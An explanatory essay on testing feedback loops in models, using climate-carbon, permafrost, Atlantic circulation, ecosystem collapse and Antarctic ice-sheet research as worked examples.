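Testing additions one at a time can miss their combined effect. *Earlier collapse of Anthropocene ecosystems driven by multiple faster and noisier drivers* describes simulations of four ecosystems under one or more outside pressures. In the Easter Island model, when trees were cleared fairly slowly, adding two pressures moved the median collapse from year 1,179 to year 563. About 18% of the Easter Island collapses under extra pressures happened at clearance rates too low to cause collapse alone. In a model of the fishery at Lake Chilika in India,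 adding two pressures moved the median collapse by only a year. These additions were outside pressures, not loops, but loops can combine in the same way, so it is worth running the model with all the plausible loops switched on together.

### Finding the loop that drives a result

When a model has several loops, it can be hard to tell which of them caused a rise or a turning point. A method called Loops That Matter calculates, at each step of a simulation, how much of the change in each variable came through each incoming link. It then multiplies these values around each loop and scales the results so that their sizes add up to 100%.

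Richardson's epidemic model has a contagion loop, in which sick people infect others who then infect more, and a balancing loop, in which each infection leaves fewer people to infect. In a town of 1,000 where each person is either sick or still healthy, the method gives the contagion loop 99% of the influence when 10 people are sick. The two loops have equal influence when 500 are sick, which is also when the infection rate peaks. By the time 900 are sick, the balancing loop has 90% of the influence.

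The method cannot reveal a loop that is missing from the model. In a real town, people might stay at home once they saw their neighbours falling ill, which would add another balancing loop. If the model left that loop out, the method would still divide 100% of the influence between the two loops it has, with no unexplained remainder to show that one was missing. If the modeller had entered the number of healthy people as a constant, the method would attribute 100% of the influence to the contagion loop throughout.

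The percentages also don't show how much a loop changes a forecast date. The balancing loop has only 1% of the influence at the start of the epidemic, but without it the model would eventually have more sick people than the town has inhabitants. To measure the effect on a date, the modeller has to remove the loop and rerun the model.

### How an audit goes wrong

An auditor who stops after finding loops that favour one conclusion can make the forecast worse. In the electric-car example, including only the battery and charger loops gives 7.4 years, while including the balancing loops as well gives 9.6 to 11.7. Sterman warns that modellers and their clients tend to select evidence that suits them. His own criticism of Nordhaus is rather one-sided, because he lists many assumptions and says they all make deep cuts in emissions look less worthwhile. He recommends inviting critics into the modelling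 process, and the easiest way to do that here is to ask someone who expects a later date to list the balancing loops.

Double counting can happen between two loops as well as between a loop and a trend. The 20% fall in battery prices per doubling probably already includes savings from larger factories, so a separate loop for factory size would count those savings again. The same can happen with balancing loops. If mineral prices were rising during the period used to measure the 20%, they already reduced that figure, and adding the full mineral loop would slow the forecast too much. It helps to note next to each number what it includes.

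A model with too many adjustable numbers can fit almost any history. Ten years of annual sales give ten data points. A model with four loops, each with an adjustable strength and delay, has eight such numbers, and the starting level and outside growth bring the total to ten. With as many adjustable numbers as data points, the model could fit the sales record closely even if none of its loops existed.

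Even a simple model can fit for the wrong reason. A model with the battery loop and 10% outside growth produces almost the same sales curve as one with no loop and 21% outside growth. But if outside growth stopped, sales would keep rising for a while in the first model and stay flat in the second. To distinguish the two models, the forecaster can estimate the effect of output on battery prices from price records, and the effect of price on sales from places where car prices changed for other reasons. The forecaster can then check the model against the sales record, which was not used to set the loop's strength.

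## Climate tipping points: switching a loop on and off

Climate modellers can measure a feedback loop's effect by switching the loop on and off, but only if the model includes it. Current models still omit or simplify several loops that could contribute to a tipping point.

### What current models include

In the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), climate centres run the same experiments on their own Earth system models and compare the results. The latest IPCC assessment used results from the sixth round, CMIP6. The seventh round was still "on the horizon" in June 2026, according to CMIP's *Carbon Cycle, Fire, and Earth System Dynamics* (2026).

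*Land carbon response to positive, zero, and negative CO2 emissions* (Swann, Koven and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models, most of them close relatives of the CMIP6 versions. *CMIP7 data request* (McPartland, Lovato and colleagues, 2026) lists processes that the models lack or handle badly. *The TIPMIP Earth system model experiment protocol* (Jones, Bossert and colleagues, 2026) reviews the weaknesses that matter for tipping points.

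| Loop | What models include | Main gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming thaws frozen soil, which releases carbon | 3 of 10 models track soil carbon by depth, so they can keep frozen carbon separate | Gradual thaw only | Swann and colleagues; Jones and colleagues |
| Warming changes fires, which release carbon | Some models simulate fire | Too little burned area, and a rising trend that observations contradict | McPartland and colleagues |
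| Forest loss reduces rainfall, which kills more forest | Some models let plant types shift with the climate | Little or no tree death from drought and other disturbances | Swann and colleagues; McPartland and colleagues |
| Fresh water weakens the Atlantic circulation, which then brings less salt north | Models simulate currents and salinity | Errors in salinity distort the loop | Jones and colleagues |
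| One tipping element pushes another | Models that join air, sea and land can simulate some links | Few experiments so far | Jones and colleagues |

Permafrost modelling has improved a little. The two CMIP6 models with permafrost carbon share a land component, but the third model in the newer set, GFDL-ESM4, uses an independently developed one. Many models still hold too little carbon, which limits how much they can release. The IPCC estimates that land holds about 3,350 billion tonnes of carbon, including 1,200 billion in permafrost, while the ten models start with an average of 1,860 billion.

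Including a fire loop doesn't guarantee a better forecast. If a model simulates growing fires where satellites show shrinking ones, the loop may push the forecast the wrong way. A model with a fixed map of plant types leaves out part of the loop between trees and rain, because a drying forest can lose leaves but can't turn into grassland.

Ice sheets are often outside the loop too. In the tipping-point project TIPMIP, separate ice-sheet models run on the output of Earth system models, so the simulated meltwater can't alter the ocean in the original run. Newer models may close some of these gaps. The European project TipESM uses models with recent improvements to ice sheets, vegetation and permafrost, according to CORDIS, the EU's research portal. The preprint *Informing low-order models of climate tipping elements* (Bochow, Krönke and colleagues, 2026) points out that many risk assessments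 still rely on idealised equations for the links between tipping elements. It proposes basing those equations on the larger models.

### When carbon dioxide is an input

Until recently, most climate projections deliberately left out a much larger loop. Modellers set the carbon dioxide concentration for each future year in advance, so warming in the model could not change it. Almost all the CMIP6 scenario runs worked this way. McPartland and colleagues expect CMIP7 to use emissions as the input instead and let each model calculate the concentration.

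The older method included an average estimate of the loop, because the typed-in concentrations came from simpler models that already contained one, but it left out the uncertainty. Carbon Brief's *How ‘carbon-cycle feedbacks’ could make global warming worse* (2020) estimated the effect of including that uncertainty. In a scenario with moderate cuts in emissions, average warming by 2100 rose only from 2.5 to 2.6 °C, but the top of the range rose from 3.3 to 4.0 °C.

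Some of the evidence behind those figures shows that checking models against the past may not narrow their forecasts much. Researchers ran 57 variants of one Hadley Centre model and kept the 27 that reproduced past carbon dioxide concentrations. Under very high emissions, those 27 still produced concentrations ranging from about 850 to 1,600 parts per million (ppm) in 2100, compared with 936 in the standard scenario.

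Nearly all of these models also omit a balancing loop. Warming may damage the economy, and a smaller economy burns less fuel. Carbon Brief cites a 2019 paper that found that, in high-emission scenarios, this loop might offset all of the positive feedback from land and sea.

### The carbon-cycle test

The best-developed on-and-off test comes from C4MIP, a project within CMIP that studies the loop between climate and the carbon cycle. Arora, Katavouta and colleagues (2020), in *Carbon–concentration and carbon–climate feedbacks in CMIP6 models*, report results from 11 models. In each run, carbon dioxide starts at about 285 ppm and rises by 1% a year until it has quadrupled, which takes 140 years. The runs differ in which parts of the model respond to the rise:

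- **Biology and chemistry only.** Plants and the ocean respond to the extra carbon dioxide, but the calculation of heat in the atmosphere uses the old concentration.
- **Climate only.** The planet warms, but plants and the ocean respond directly only to the old concentration.
- **Both.** Everything responds to the rising concentration.

Two numbers describe the results. The first, β, is how much carbon the land or ocean gains for each extra ppm in the air. The second, γ, is how much it gains for each degree of warming, and it is usually negative. If c is the rise in concentration and T the warming, the change in stored carbon, ΔC, is

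both: ΔC₁ = βc + γT₁

biology and chemistry only: ΔC₂ = βc + γT₂

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes βc and leaves

γ = (ΔC₁ − ΔC₂) / (T₁ − T₂)

T₂ is small but not zero, because plants partly close their pores when carbon dioxide is plentiful, which reduces evaporation and warms the land slightly. Treating T₂ as zero changes γ by about 5%.

The table gives the average and standard deviation across the 11 models, in billions of tonnes of carbon.

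| | Gain per extra ppm (β) | Gain per °C of warming (γ) |
|---|---|---|
| Land | 0.97 ± 0.40 | −45.1 ± 50.6 |
| Ocean | 0.79 ± 0.07 | −17.2 ± 5.0 |

When carbon dioxide has quadrupled, the air contains an extra 855 ppm. Without warming, the land in the average model would take up about 0.97 × 855 = 830 billion tonnes of carbon. In the runs with both extra carbon dioxide and warming, it takes up 635 billion, so warming cancels nearly a quarter of the gain.

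### From the runs to a loop gain

None of these runs contains the complete loop. The concentration follows the same path in all three, so carbon lost from the soil never raises it. The experiment measures the links separately, and the analyst has to combine them.

Each degree of warming releases 45 + 17 = 62 billion tonnes of carbon from the land and ocean. Only part of this stays in the air, because each extra ppm of carbon dioxide makes the land and ocean absorb another 1.76 billion tonnes. One ppm in the air is 2.12 billion tonnes of carbon, so the concentration rises by 62 / (2.12 + 1.76) = 16 ppm for each degree.

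The results imply that quadrupling carbon dioxide warms these models by roughly 4.5 °C, or 0.005 °C per ppm. The loop gain is then 16 × 0.005 = 0.08, which raises warming by about 9%. If a model without the loop predicts that a steadily warming planet will cross some threshold in 100 years, adding the loop shortens that to about 92 years.

An auditor who included the loss of carbon from warm soils and seas but left out the extra uptake would get 29 ppm per degree instead of 16, and a gain almost twice as large. The extra uptake is the balancing loop, and it is the stronger of the two. Arora and colleagues cite earlier work in which its effect on the emissions compatible with a given concentration was 4 to 4.5 times as large as the effect of warming.

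The spread between models is wide. Raising or lowering the land value of γ by one standard deviation gives a gain of about 0.015 or 0.15, respectively, so the extra warming could be 2% or 17%. At one standard deviation above the mean, warming slightly increases the carbon on land, so the land part of the loop no longer speeds up warming. The values and their spread hardly changed between CMIP5 and CMIP6. Swann and colleagues described the disagreement about the land as "stubbornly large" in 2026, and CMIP7 has not yet produced a replacement set.

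### Why the same test can give different answers

The result of switching a loop on and off depends on which other processes are running. Researchers can estimate the ocean's γ from the climate-only run, or from the difference between the run with both effects and the run with only biology and chemistry. The second method gives a value two to three times as large. Warming weakens the currents that carry carbon into the deep ocean, but this reduces carbon storage less in the climate-only run, because little extra carbon has built up at the surface for the currents to carry down.

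Arora and colleagues therefore prefer to start with the full system and remove the warming. This makes sense for forecasting, since real warming comes with extra carbon dioxide. The choice of runs changes the average γ for land by up to 26%, and in one model it changes the sign of the ocean's γ.

Leaving nitrogen out of a model can distort both loops. Plants need nitrogen as well as carbon dioxide, so a shortage of nitrogen limits how much extra carbon they can store. Warming makes dead plant matter rot faster, which releases nitrogen and helps plants grow, replacing some of the carbon that the soil loses. On average, models that simulate nitrogen therefore have a weaker balancing loop and a weaker positive loop. Six of the 11 CMIP6 models simulate nitrogen, compared with two of the eight CMIP5 models in the earlier comparison.

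Wrong parameter values can matter as much as missing loops. The Canadian climate centre's model took up less carbon on land than the average CMIP5 model, but its successor took up more than any other CMIP6 model in the comparison. The main reason was that the developers, without adding a loop, had used records of the past carbon budget to retune the parameters that control how photosynthesis adjusts to high carbon dioxide.

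### What permafrost adds

The IPCC's 2021 assessment estimated that thawing permafrost would release about 18 billion tonnes of carbon as carbon dioxide per degree of warming by 2100, with a range from 3 to 41 billion. At 2 °C of warming, the central estimate is 36 billion tonnes. Arora and colleagues found that 1,000 billion tonnes of emitted carbon causes 1.77 °C of warming on average, so permafrost would add about 0.06 °C, or 0.01 to 0.15 °C across the IPCC's range.

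The planet has been warming by about 0.02 °C a year, so leaving out the permafrost loop would make a forecast of when warming reaches 2 °C about three years too late, or seven at the top of the range. If warming reaches 2 °C well before 2100, less carbon will have escaped by then and the error will be smaller. A carbon budget that ignored permafrost would be about 36 billion tonnes too large, which is three to four years of emissions at roughly today's rate.

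These figures leave out methane and most abrupt thaw. If abrupt thaw doubles the warming effect, as Schädel and colleagues think it might, permafrost would add roughly 0.13 °C and bring forward the date of reaching 2 °C by six years. Even then, the loop is much weaker this century than one might expect from the 1,200 billion tonnes of frozen carbon. It would matter more over several centuries, because thaw continues long after the air has warmed.

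Permafrost may not have a single global tipping point. Jones and colleagues cite research that finds continued permafrost loss with each increment of warming, so there is probably no safe level of warming. Some patches of ground may collapse suddenly even though the total amount of permafrost worldwide changes gradually.

### Inferring a missing loop from ice cores

An analyst can also estimate a loop's strength without knowing every process in it. Margaret Torn and John Harte did this in *Missing feedbacks, asymmetric uncertainties, and the underestimation of future warming*. Air trapped in ancient ice shows that carbon dioxide and methane rose during past warm periods. Torn and Harte used these records to estimate how much the gases rise with temperature, then combined this estimate with the warming the gases cause in climate models to calculate the feedback.

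Adding this feedback widened the range of warming for doubled carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5 °C to 1.6–6.0 °C. Starting from 1.2 °C without feedback, the gain formula implies that the gain rose from 0.20 to 0.25 at the low end and from 0.73 to 0.80 at the high end. A loop that adds only 0.05 to 0.07 to the gain therefore accounts for the whole change.

A gain of 0.06 is equivalent to carbon dioxide rising by about 10 ppm per degree of warming from its pre-industrial level, or about 20 ppm per degree from twice that level, where each ppm causes less warming. The C4MIP average is similar at 16 ppm per degree, although individual models range from about 3 to 29. The agreement between such different methods is encouraging but loose, since the ice-core estimate includes methane and much slower changes, and the C4MIP runs cover only carbon dioxide over 140 years.

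The ice-core method assumes that temperature caused the changes in greenhouse gases. But the gases also caused warming, and changes in the Earth's orbit affected ice, oceans and plants throughout the ice ages. If some of these changes raised greenhouse gases independently of global temperature, the estimate is too high. The method also assumes that future warming will release gases as readily as the end of an ice age did, when huge ice sheets were retreating and the oceans had thousands of years to respond. Adding the estimate to a model that already has its own carbon cycle would count part of the loop twice.

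### Slower recovery as a warning

A third test uses the system's own ups and downs. Near a tipping point, the loops that return a system to normal barely outweigh those that push it away, so it recovers slowly from small disturbances. Suppose x is the distance from normal and each year's value depends on the last:

x(next year) = a · x(this year) + a random disturbance

If the system recovers at a rate k per year, then a = e^(−k). The number a is also the autocorrelation, the correlation between successive values. As the system approaches the tipping point, k falls towards 0 and a rises towards 1.

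With a = 0.5, a disturbance of 10 shrinks to 5, 2.5 and 1.25 over the next three years. With a = 0.9, it shrinks only to 9, 8.1 and 7.3. Slow recovery also lets disturbances accumulate. The variance of x equals the variance of the yearly disturbances divided by 1 − a², so it is about four times as large at a = 0.9 as at a = 0.5.

The recovery rate is proportional to 1 − f, where f is the total loop gain. If a system without feedback has an autocorrelation of 0.37, a gain of 0.5 raises this to 0.61 and a gain of 0.9 raises it to 0.90. Testing for rising autocorrelation can therefore detect the effect of a loop that nobody has modelled, though it can't identify the loop. The test can also give a false alarm, because autocorrelation rises when disturbances last longer, as when weather patterns become more persistent.

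Detecting the change in autocorrelation takes a lot of data. With fifty yearly values and a true autocorrelation of 0.67, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.1. A rise from 0.61 to 0.67 would be too small to detect with that much error, even though the system had moved closer to tipping.

### Can slower recovery date an Atlantic collapse?

The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm surface water north and returns cold water south at depth. In *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen (2023) used slower recovery to predict when it might collapse. Direct measurements cover only a few decades, so they used sea-surface temperatures south of Greenland since 1870 as a stand-in. They found rising variance and autocorrelation, both signs of slower recovery, then fitted a simple model of a system approaching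 a tipping point and extended it forward. Their central date was 2057, with a 95% range from 2025 to 2095.

A simplified calculation shows how sensitive such a date is to small errors in k. In the standard model of a tipping point, k² falls in a straight line if outside pressure rises steadily, and the collapse comes when it reaches zero. Suppose k falls from 0.50 to 0.40 over a century. Then k² falls from 0.25 to 0.16, and at that rate the collapse is about 180 years away. If k had fallen to 0.35 instead, the collapse would be 96 years away, and if it had fallen only to 0.45, about 430. Those two values of k correspond to autocorrelations of 0.70 and 0.64, which differ by less than the standard error from 50 yearly values. Longer records reduce that error, but the date still depends on the assumed curve. If k itself fell in a straight line, the original example would give 400 years instead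 of 180.

In *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data*, Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues (2024) questioned whether the simple model's assumptions will hold in the future and whether temperatures in one patch of ocean represent the whole circulation. They also objected that the early temperature records have many gaps, so changes in how people measured temperatures and filled the gaps could look like changes in the ocean. When they included these uncertainties in the calculation, the possible tipping dates ranged from 2050 to 8065.

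Ben-Yami and colleagues have the better argument about the date. The range from 2025 to 2095 covers only random error within one model and one treatment of the data, and the other uncertainties are larger. Their result means that this record can't be used to predict when a collapse would happen, but it doesn't make a collapse less likely.

Jones and colleagues report that René van Westen and colleagues later developed a more direct indicator, based on the buoyancy of surface water, and applied it to CMIP6 projections. Van Westen's team found a greater than 50% chance that the circulation would pass a critical point this century if emissions followed a middle path. The indicator uses more of the physics than a trend in autocorrelation does, but it still depends on models with known salinity errors. The collapse would not be complete until some time after the circulation passed the critical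 point.

### Experiments on tipping itself

Jones and colleagues designed an experiment in which the models calculate carbon dioxide from emissions and warm by about 2 °C a century. When a model reaches 2 °C of warming, and again at 4 °C, the researchers branch off a run in which emissions stop for at least 300 years. Any further change in these runs must come from slow responses or feedback loops, because emissions have ended. Fifty years after emissions stop, the researchers branch off another run that removes carbon dioxide from the atmosphere, to see whether the changes reverse.

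The basic experiment requires only one run per model, which may be too few. In one model, the Atlantic circulation collapsed in some runs because of chance variation, so a single run could easily miss a collapse. The experiment also leaves out deforestation, a major pressure on the Amazon.

Many researchers suspect that Earth system models are too stable, perhaps because their builders unconsciously favoured stable versions. If a model's basic runs show no tipping, the real danger could be small, or the model could lack the loops that would cause tipping. Jones and colleagues therefore propose further runs that force a tipping event, so that researchers can compare the same model with and without it.

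Several groups presented early results at a meeting in Tokyo described in MPI-GEA's *Tokyo TIPMIP General Assembly and Kyoto CMIP workshop* (2026). According to DKRZ's *First steps towards the realisation of the Tipping Point Modelling Intercomparison Project*, the comparison between models had begun by the end of April 2026, but data from separate ocean experiments on the stability of the Atlantic circulation were still to come.

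### Early collapse without a missing loop

An ecosystem may collapse earlier than a model predicted because the model lacks a positive loop, but there are other possible reasons. In *Earlier collapse of Anthropocene ecosystems driven by multiple faster and noisier drivers*, Simon Willcock and colleagues made the main pressure in four ecosystem models fluctuate at random around its trend. They also combined this noise with strong additional pressures, such as tree disease.

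| Model | Median collapse under the main pressure alone | With strong extra pressures and strong noise | Reduction in time to collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Chilika fishery | 2047 | 2035 | 38% |
| Easter Island | Year 1,179 | Year 225 | 81% |
| Forest dieback | Year 238 | Year 92 | 61% |
| Lake phosphorus | Step 848 | Step 388 | 54% |

These figures are for a fairly slow rise in the main pressure, and the fishery's percentage is measured from 2015. In the lake phosphorus model, one of the extra pressures strengthens an existing loop by returning phosphorus to the water faster. But strong noise alone also made collapse happen earlier in all four models, without any change to their loops. A run of bad years can push a system over a threshold that average conditions wouldn't reach.

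To find out whether a loop is missing, the forecaster should first run the old model with the recorded pressures, including their year-to-year swings. If the model then collapses on time, the error was in the inputs. If it still collapses too late, a missing or weak loop becomes a better explanation, and the forecaster can add one and run the model again with the same pressures.

Willcock and colleagues caution that their figures may be worst cases. The fishery model, the most complicated of the four, has four balancing loops and seven positive ones, and its tipping date moved the least. Real ecosystems may have still more balancing loops. Noise and fast pressures also weaken the slow-recovery test, because a sudden shock can tip a system before its autocorrelation rises.

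### How often real ecosystems tip

*Reconciling global tipping point theories* (Dearing, Thompson and colleagues, 2025), which Willcock co-authored, gives a more sceptical account. It cites reviews of large ecological databases that found few threshold changes. In long lake records, water quality often changes roughly in step with nutrients and recovers when the nutrients fall, and clear early warnings are rare. The standard theory should work best in small, well-mixed lakes, so the lake evidence weakens the case for applying it to a whole forest or ocean.

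They suggest that many ecosystems behave like magnets made up of many small regions. A magnet with only one region resists an outside field and then flips all at once. In a magnet with many, the regions flip at different field strengths, so the magnet changes in a series of small steps. Each step still involves local positive feedback. A dry landscape might similarly lose its plants patch by patch, and recover in the same way if the rain returned.

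Laboratory results on magnetic metals and garnets are only an analogy for the Amazon and can't settle how it will behave. The records of real ecosystems are also too short to rule out changes that take centuries or need more warming than has occurred so far. But the argument does point to a gap in many tipping forecasts, because evidence of a strong loop in one patch of forest doesn't show that the whole forest will collapse at once. A forecaster who gives a single date for the whole forest also needs evidence that losing one patch would cause its neighbours to collapse, such as measurements of how much of their rain comes from that patch.

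## Ice sheets: checking a proposed loop against the past and against physics

In 2007 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 cm between 1980–1999 and 2090–2099, depending on emissions and the climate model. It assumed that ice from Greenland and Antarctica would keep flowing into the sea at the rates of 1993–2003. The IPCC said it had left out future rapid changes in ice flow because nobody understood them well enough. If the extra flow grew in proportion to warming, it said, the top of the range would rise by 10 to 20 cm. It declined to give a best estimate or an upper bound for sea level rise, so people who quoted 59 cm as the worst case had misread the projection.

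Ice-sheet models of that period could hardly have filled the gap. Pattyn (2018), in *The paradigm shift in Antarctic ice sheet modelling*, explains that early models divided Antarctica into squares about 50 km wide and assumed that ice deforms mainly by shearing near its bed. This assumption works for most of the interior but fails near the edges, where the fast changes happen, so the modelled ice sheet responded slowly to any change in conditions.

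The IPCC also expected Antarctica as a whole to gain ice this century, because warmer air brings more snow. Satellites instead recorded a loss, which raised sea level by 0.76 ± 0.39 cm between 1992 and 2017, according to the estimate used in *Revisiting Antarctic ice loss due to marine ice-cliff instability* (Edwards, Brandon and colleagues, 2019). *Hard rocks and deep wetlands beneath Thwaites Glacier in Antarctica* reports that Thwaites, in West Antarctica, has lost about 60 billion tonnes of ice a year since 2002. So the omitted changes in ice flow were real and already outweighed the extra snow. But at the average rate of 1992–2017, the loss would raise sea level by only 3 cm in a century, and the observations could not show how much faster it would become.

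### How an ice sheet can speed up its own loss

Much of West Antarctica's ice rests on rock far below sea level. At the coast, the ice begins to float at the grounding line, and the floating part is called an ice shelf. Ice shelves press against the sides of bays and against bumps on the seabed, which holds back the ice behind them.

**Retreat on a bed that deepens inland.** If the sea thins a shelf, the ice behind it flows faster and the grounding line retreats. Where the bed slopes down inland, the grounding line retreats into thicker ice, which flows out much faster. If the flow rose with the fourth power of thickness, ice 10% thicker would flow 46% faster. The faster flow causes more retreat, a loop glaciologists call the marine ice sheet instability. The retreat stops where the bed rises again or where something holds the ice back, such as a regrown shelf or a rough patch of bed.

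This loop can be slow. DeConto and Pollard (2016), in *Contribution of Antarctica to past and future sea-level rise*, found that West Antarctica took several thousand years to retreat this way if the air did not warm, even with the nearby seas more than 3 °C warmer. Researchers disagree about whether the loop has started. *Warming of +1.5 °C is too high for polar ice sheets* cites an analysis in which today's retreat is not yet irreversible but would become so if present conditions lasted, adding 2.7 to 3.5 m to sea level over millennia.

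**Collapse of tall ice cliffs.** If an ice shelf disappears entirely, the grounded ice behind it ends in a cliff. Ice that is just about to float has about a ninth of its thickness above the water, so ice 800 m thick makes a cliff about 90 m high. DeConto and Pollard calculate that at about this height the weight of the cliff exceeds the strength of the ice, and its face breaks off. Where the bed deepens inland, the next face is taller and breaks more easily. This process, called the marine ice cliff instability, needs a trigger. In their model, the trigger is mostly meltwater, which fills cracks in the shelves and splits them, as happened to the Larsen B shelf in 2002.

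As an ice sheet melts, its surface sinks into warmer air, which causes more melting. This loop threatens Greenland and also operates in Antarctica. DeConto and Pollard's model warms the air by 0.008 °C for each metre the surface drops, so 100 m of lowering adds 0.8 °C. That warming also increases rain and snow by about 6% in the model, and the extra snow acts as a weak balancing loop. When the regional climate was also allowed to respond to the shrinking ice sheet, it added 1.3 m to their projection of 12.3 m of sea-level rise by 2500 under very high emissions.

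Tides can push warm seawater past the grounding line and under grounded ice, where it melts the ice from below and opens a path for more water. *“Every Tenth of a Degree” Pushes Antarctica Closer to Potential New Threshold* (2024), a summary by the ice and climate campaign group ICCI, describes modelling in which slight ocean warming triggers runaway intrusion.

Rising bedrock and falling local sea level oppose the retreat. As an ice sheet shrinks, the rock beneath it rises and the ice's gravity attracts less seawater, both of which make the water at the grounding line shallower. The rock under part of West Antarctica rises unusually fast, so some researchers hoped that this balancing loop would save the ice. In *The Paris Climate Agreement and future sea-level rise from Antarctica*, DeConto, Pollard and colleagues (2021) simulated such fast-rising rock under all of West Antarctica and found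 that it did little to slow the retreat over the next two centuries.

Standard projections of Antarctica include these loops unevenly.

| Loop | Direction | In standard projections today? |
|---|---|---|
| Retreat on a bed that deepens inland | Positive | Yes |
| Collapse of tall ice cliffs | Positive | Rarely |
| Surface lowering | Positive | In some models, as a correction for height |
| Seawater under grounded ice | Positive | Rarely |
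| Rising bedrock and falling local sea level | Balancing | In some models, usually simplified |

An omitted loop can have a different sign in different models. When DeConto and colleagues added Antarctic meltwater to the ocean of a climate model, the deeper water around most of the continent warmed by 2–4 °C, but sea ice spread and the air cooled by more than 5 °C. In their ice model, surface melt splits and destroys ice shelves, so the cooling had the larger effect and the retreat slowed. In another group's ice model, which did not include this splitting, the same meltwater sped up the retreat.

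### Adding the cliff loop

DeConto and Pollard added cliff collapse because their model simulated too little ice loss in past warm periods. During the Last Interglacial, 130,000 to 115,000 years ago, the world was at most about 2 °C warmer than in preindustrial times, yet sea level was 6 to 9 m higher than today. They estimated Antarctica's share at 3.6 to 7.4 m, but earlier versions of the model produced about 1 m. For the mid-Pliocene, about three million years ago, those versions produced 7 m, while some reconstructions put the total sea-level rise at 10 to 30 m.

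In the new version, ice cliffs retreated once they stood 80 m above the water, and the rate rose to 3 km a year for cliffs of 100 m or more. Meltwater could also split the ice shelves. With these changes, the model had Antarctica adding 6 to 7.5 m to sea level in the Last Interglacial and 11.3 m in the Pliocene.

They then ran 64 versions of the model, with four settings each for how fast the ocean melts shelves, how much meltwater deepens cracks, and how fast cliffs can retreat. They kept the versions that matched both warm periods and ran them forward. Under RCP8.5, a very high emissions scenario, Antarctica added 105 ± 30 cm to sea level by 2100. Carbon Brief's *Studies shed new light on Antarctica's future contribution to sea level rise* contrasts this result with the IPCC's likely range from three years earlier, −6 to +12 cm by 2081–2100.

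The projection of about a metre depended heavily on how much Antarctic ice the model was required to lose in the Pliocene. The 105 cm figure came from versions that lost enough ice to raise sea level by at least 10 m. With a minimum of 5 m, which the geological evidence also allowed, the result was 64 ± 49 cm.

### When two versions fit equally well

Sixty-four runs are too few to show the distribution of possible outcomes. Edwards and colleagues built an emulator, a fast statistical model fitted to those runs that predicts the original model's results from its settings. They used it to try far more combinations of settings, with and without the cliff loop, and compared the results with evidence from the Pliocene and the Last Interglacial and with the satellite record of 1992–2017.

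With the loop, the most likely contribution by 2100 under very high emissions was 45 cm, but the distribution had a long upper tail, with a median of 79 cm and a 36% chance of more than a metre. People often cite the 45 cm figure as a correction of the 2016 result, which leaves out this tail. Without the loop, the most likely value was 15 cm, the median was 21 cm, and the 95th percentile was 39 cm.

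The past gave little basis for choosing between versions with and without the cliff loop, which was more damaging for the 2016 argument. Of the versions with the loop, 55% matched all three periods, compared with 51% of those without it.

A short calculation converts these shares into evidence. Let p be the probability that an analyst gives the loop before looking at the record. If every setting was equally likely beforehand, as Edwards and colleagues assumed, the probability afterwards is

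0.55p / (0.55p + 0.51(1 − p))

An analyst who starts with 50% confidence in the loop ends at 52%, and one who starts at 20% ends at 21%. With the loop, the model can reproduce all three periods, which span three million years, but it does so nearly as often without the loop. A record favors one version of a model only to the extent that this version reproduces it more often than the other. If only 5% of the versions without the loop had matched, the first analyst would have moved to 92% and the second to 73%.

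The result was weak partly because Edwards and colleagues assumed that even a good ice-sheet model might miss the true Pliocene contribution by 5 m and the Last Interglacial one by 2 m. This allowance for error made the Pliocene range so wide that it excluded no version of the model. Using the satellite record alone gave almost the same projections as using all three periods. Without the allowance, the test would have looked more decisive, but only because the model was assumed to be perfect.

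The loop also matters less for the dates when some thresholds are passed than for the level in 2100. Edwards and colleagues estimated when Antarctica's contribution to sea level would very probably have passed 1 m. Switching the cliff loop off under very high emissions delayed that date much less than moving to a low-to-medium emissions scenario did. A flaw in the original model may be part of the reason. Even without the cliff loop, the emulated contribution jumped from 21 cm in 2100 to 4 m in 2200, while another group's model gave 0.9 to 1.5 m for 2200. Edwards and colleagues concluded that the original model might be too sensitive to warm air whether or not its cliffs collapsed.

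### The reply from the model's builders

In 2021, DeConto and colleagues ran 196 new versions of an improved model. All but 33 matched the satellite record, and the model could match it with or without the loop (cliff collapse and the splitting of shelves). But without the loop, no version melted enough ice in the Last Interglacial or the Pliocene.

The 2021 paper attributed its disagreement with Edwards and colleagues to newer Pliocene data, which put Antarctica's contribution to sea level at 11 to 21 m. The allowance for model error also matters, because a version that produces 7 m fails a strict test of 11 to 21 m but passes if the model may be wrong by 5 m. Edwards and colleagues could offset the absence of cliff collapse by raising ocean melting to as much as ten times the standard rate, whereas the 2021 versions all used a single melting rate. This probably made it harder for the 2021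 model to pass without cliff collapse.

Even if the strict test is right, it shows only that the model without cliff collapse is missing something. DeConto and colleagues name other candidates themselves. One model reproduced Pliocene retreat in East Antarctica with melting beneath grounded ice, although critics have questioned its physics, and different rules for how ice slides over its bed can also speed up the loss. Suppose an analyst gives equal probability to cliff collapse, some other missing process, and nothing missing. If the first two match the record equally often and the third never does, the probability of the third drops to zero and the other two rise to 50% each, so the test doesn't help the analyst choose between them.

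The old records also show how much ice melted more reliably than how fast it melted. In the 2021 runs, raising the top speed of cliff retreat beyond a certain point did not increase ice loss in either period, because all the vulnerable ice had already gone. Doubling that speed from 13 to 26 km a year did not change the Last Interglacial result. The record therefore cannot rule out such speeds, though they would greatly raise a forecast for 2100.

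Records from particular places may be a better test than a global sea-level total. *The Ronne Ice Shelf survived the last interglacial* reports that this large Antarctic ice shelf was still there during that period. A simulation that matches the sea level of that period but loses the Ronne shelf therefore puts ice loss in the wrong place.

The new model's projection was much lower. Under very high emissions, the median was 34 cm by 2100 and didn't reach 1 m until 2125. The projection fell because of better model physics and new climate inputs that delayed surface melting by about 25 years, even though the researchers had raised the maximum speed of cliff retreat from 5 to 13 km a year. A fast loop can't start before its trigger, so an error in the trigger's date passes almost directly into the forecast.

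### What a short hindcast can detect

The satellite record is the most precise of the three, but it is short. If a loop made ice loss grow by 1% a year, the total loss over 25 years would be only about 14% larger than at a steady rate, which is well within the measured total's uncertainty of about 50%. Over a century, the same loop would add about 70%. A loop that made the loss grow by 10% a year would be easy to detect, because it would more than quadruple the 25-year total.

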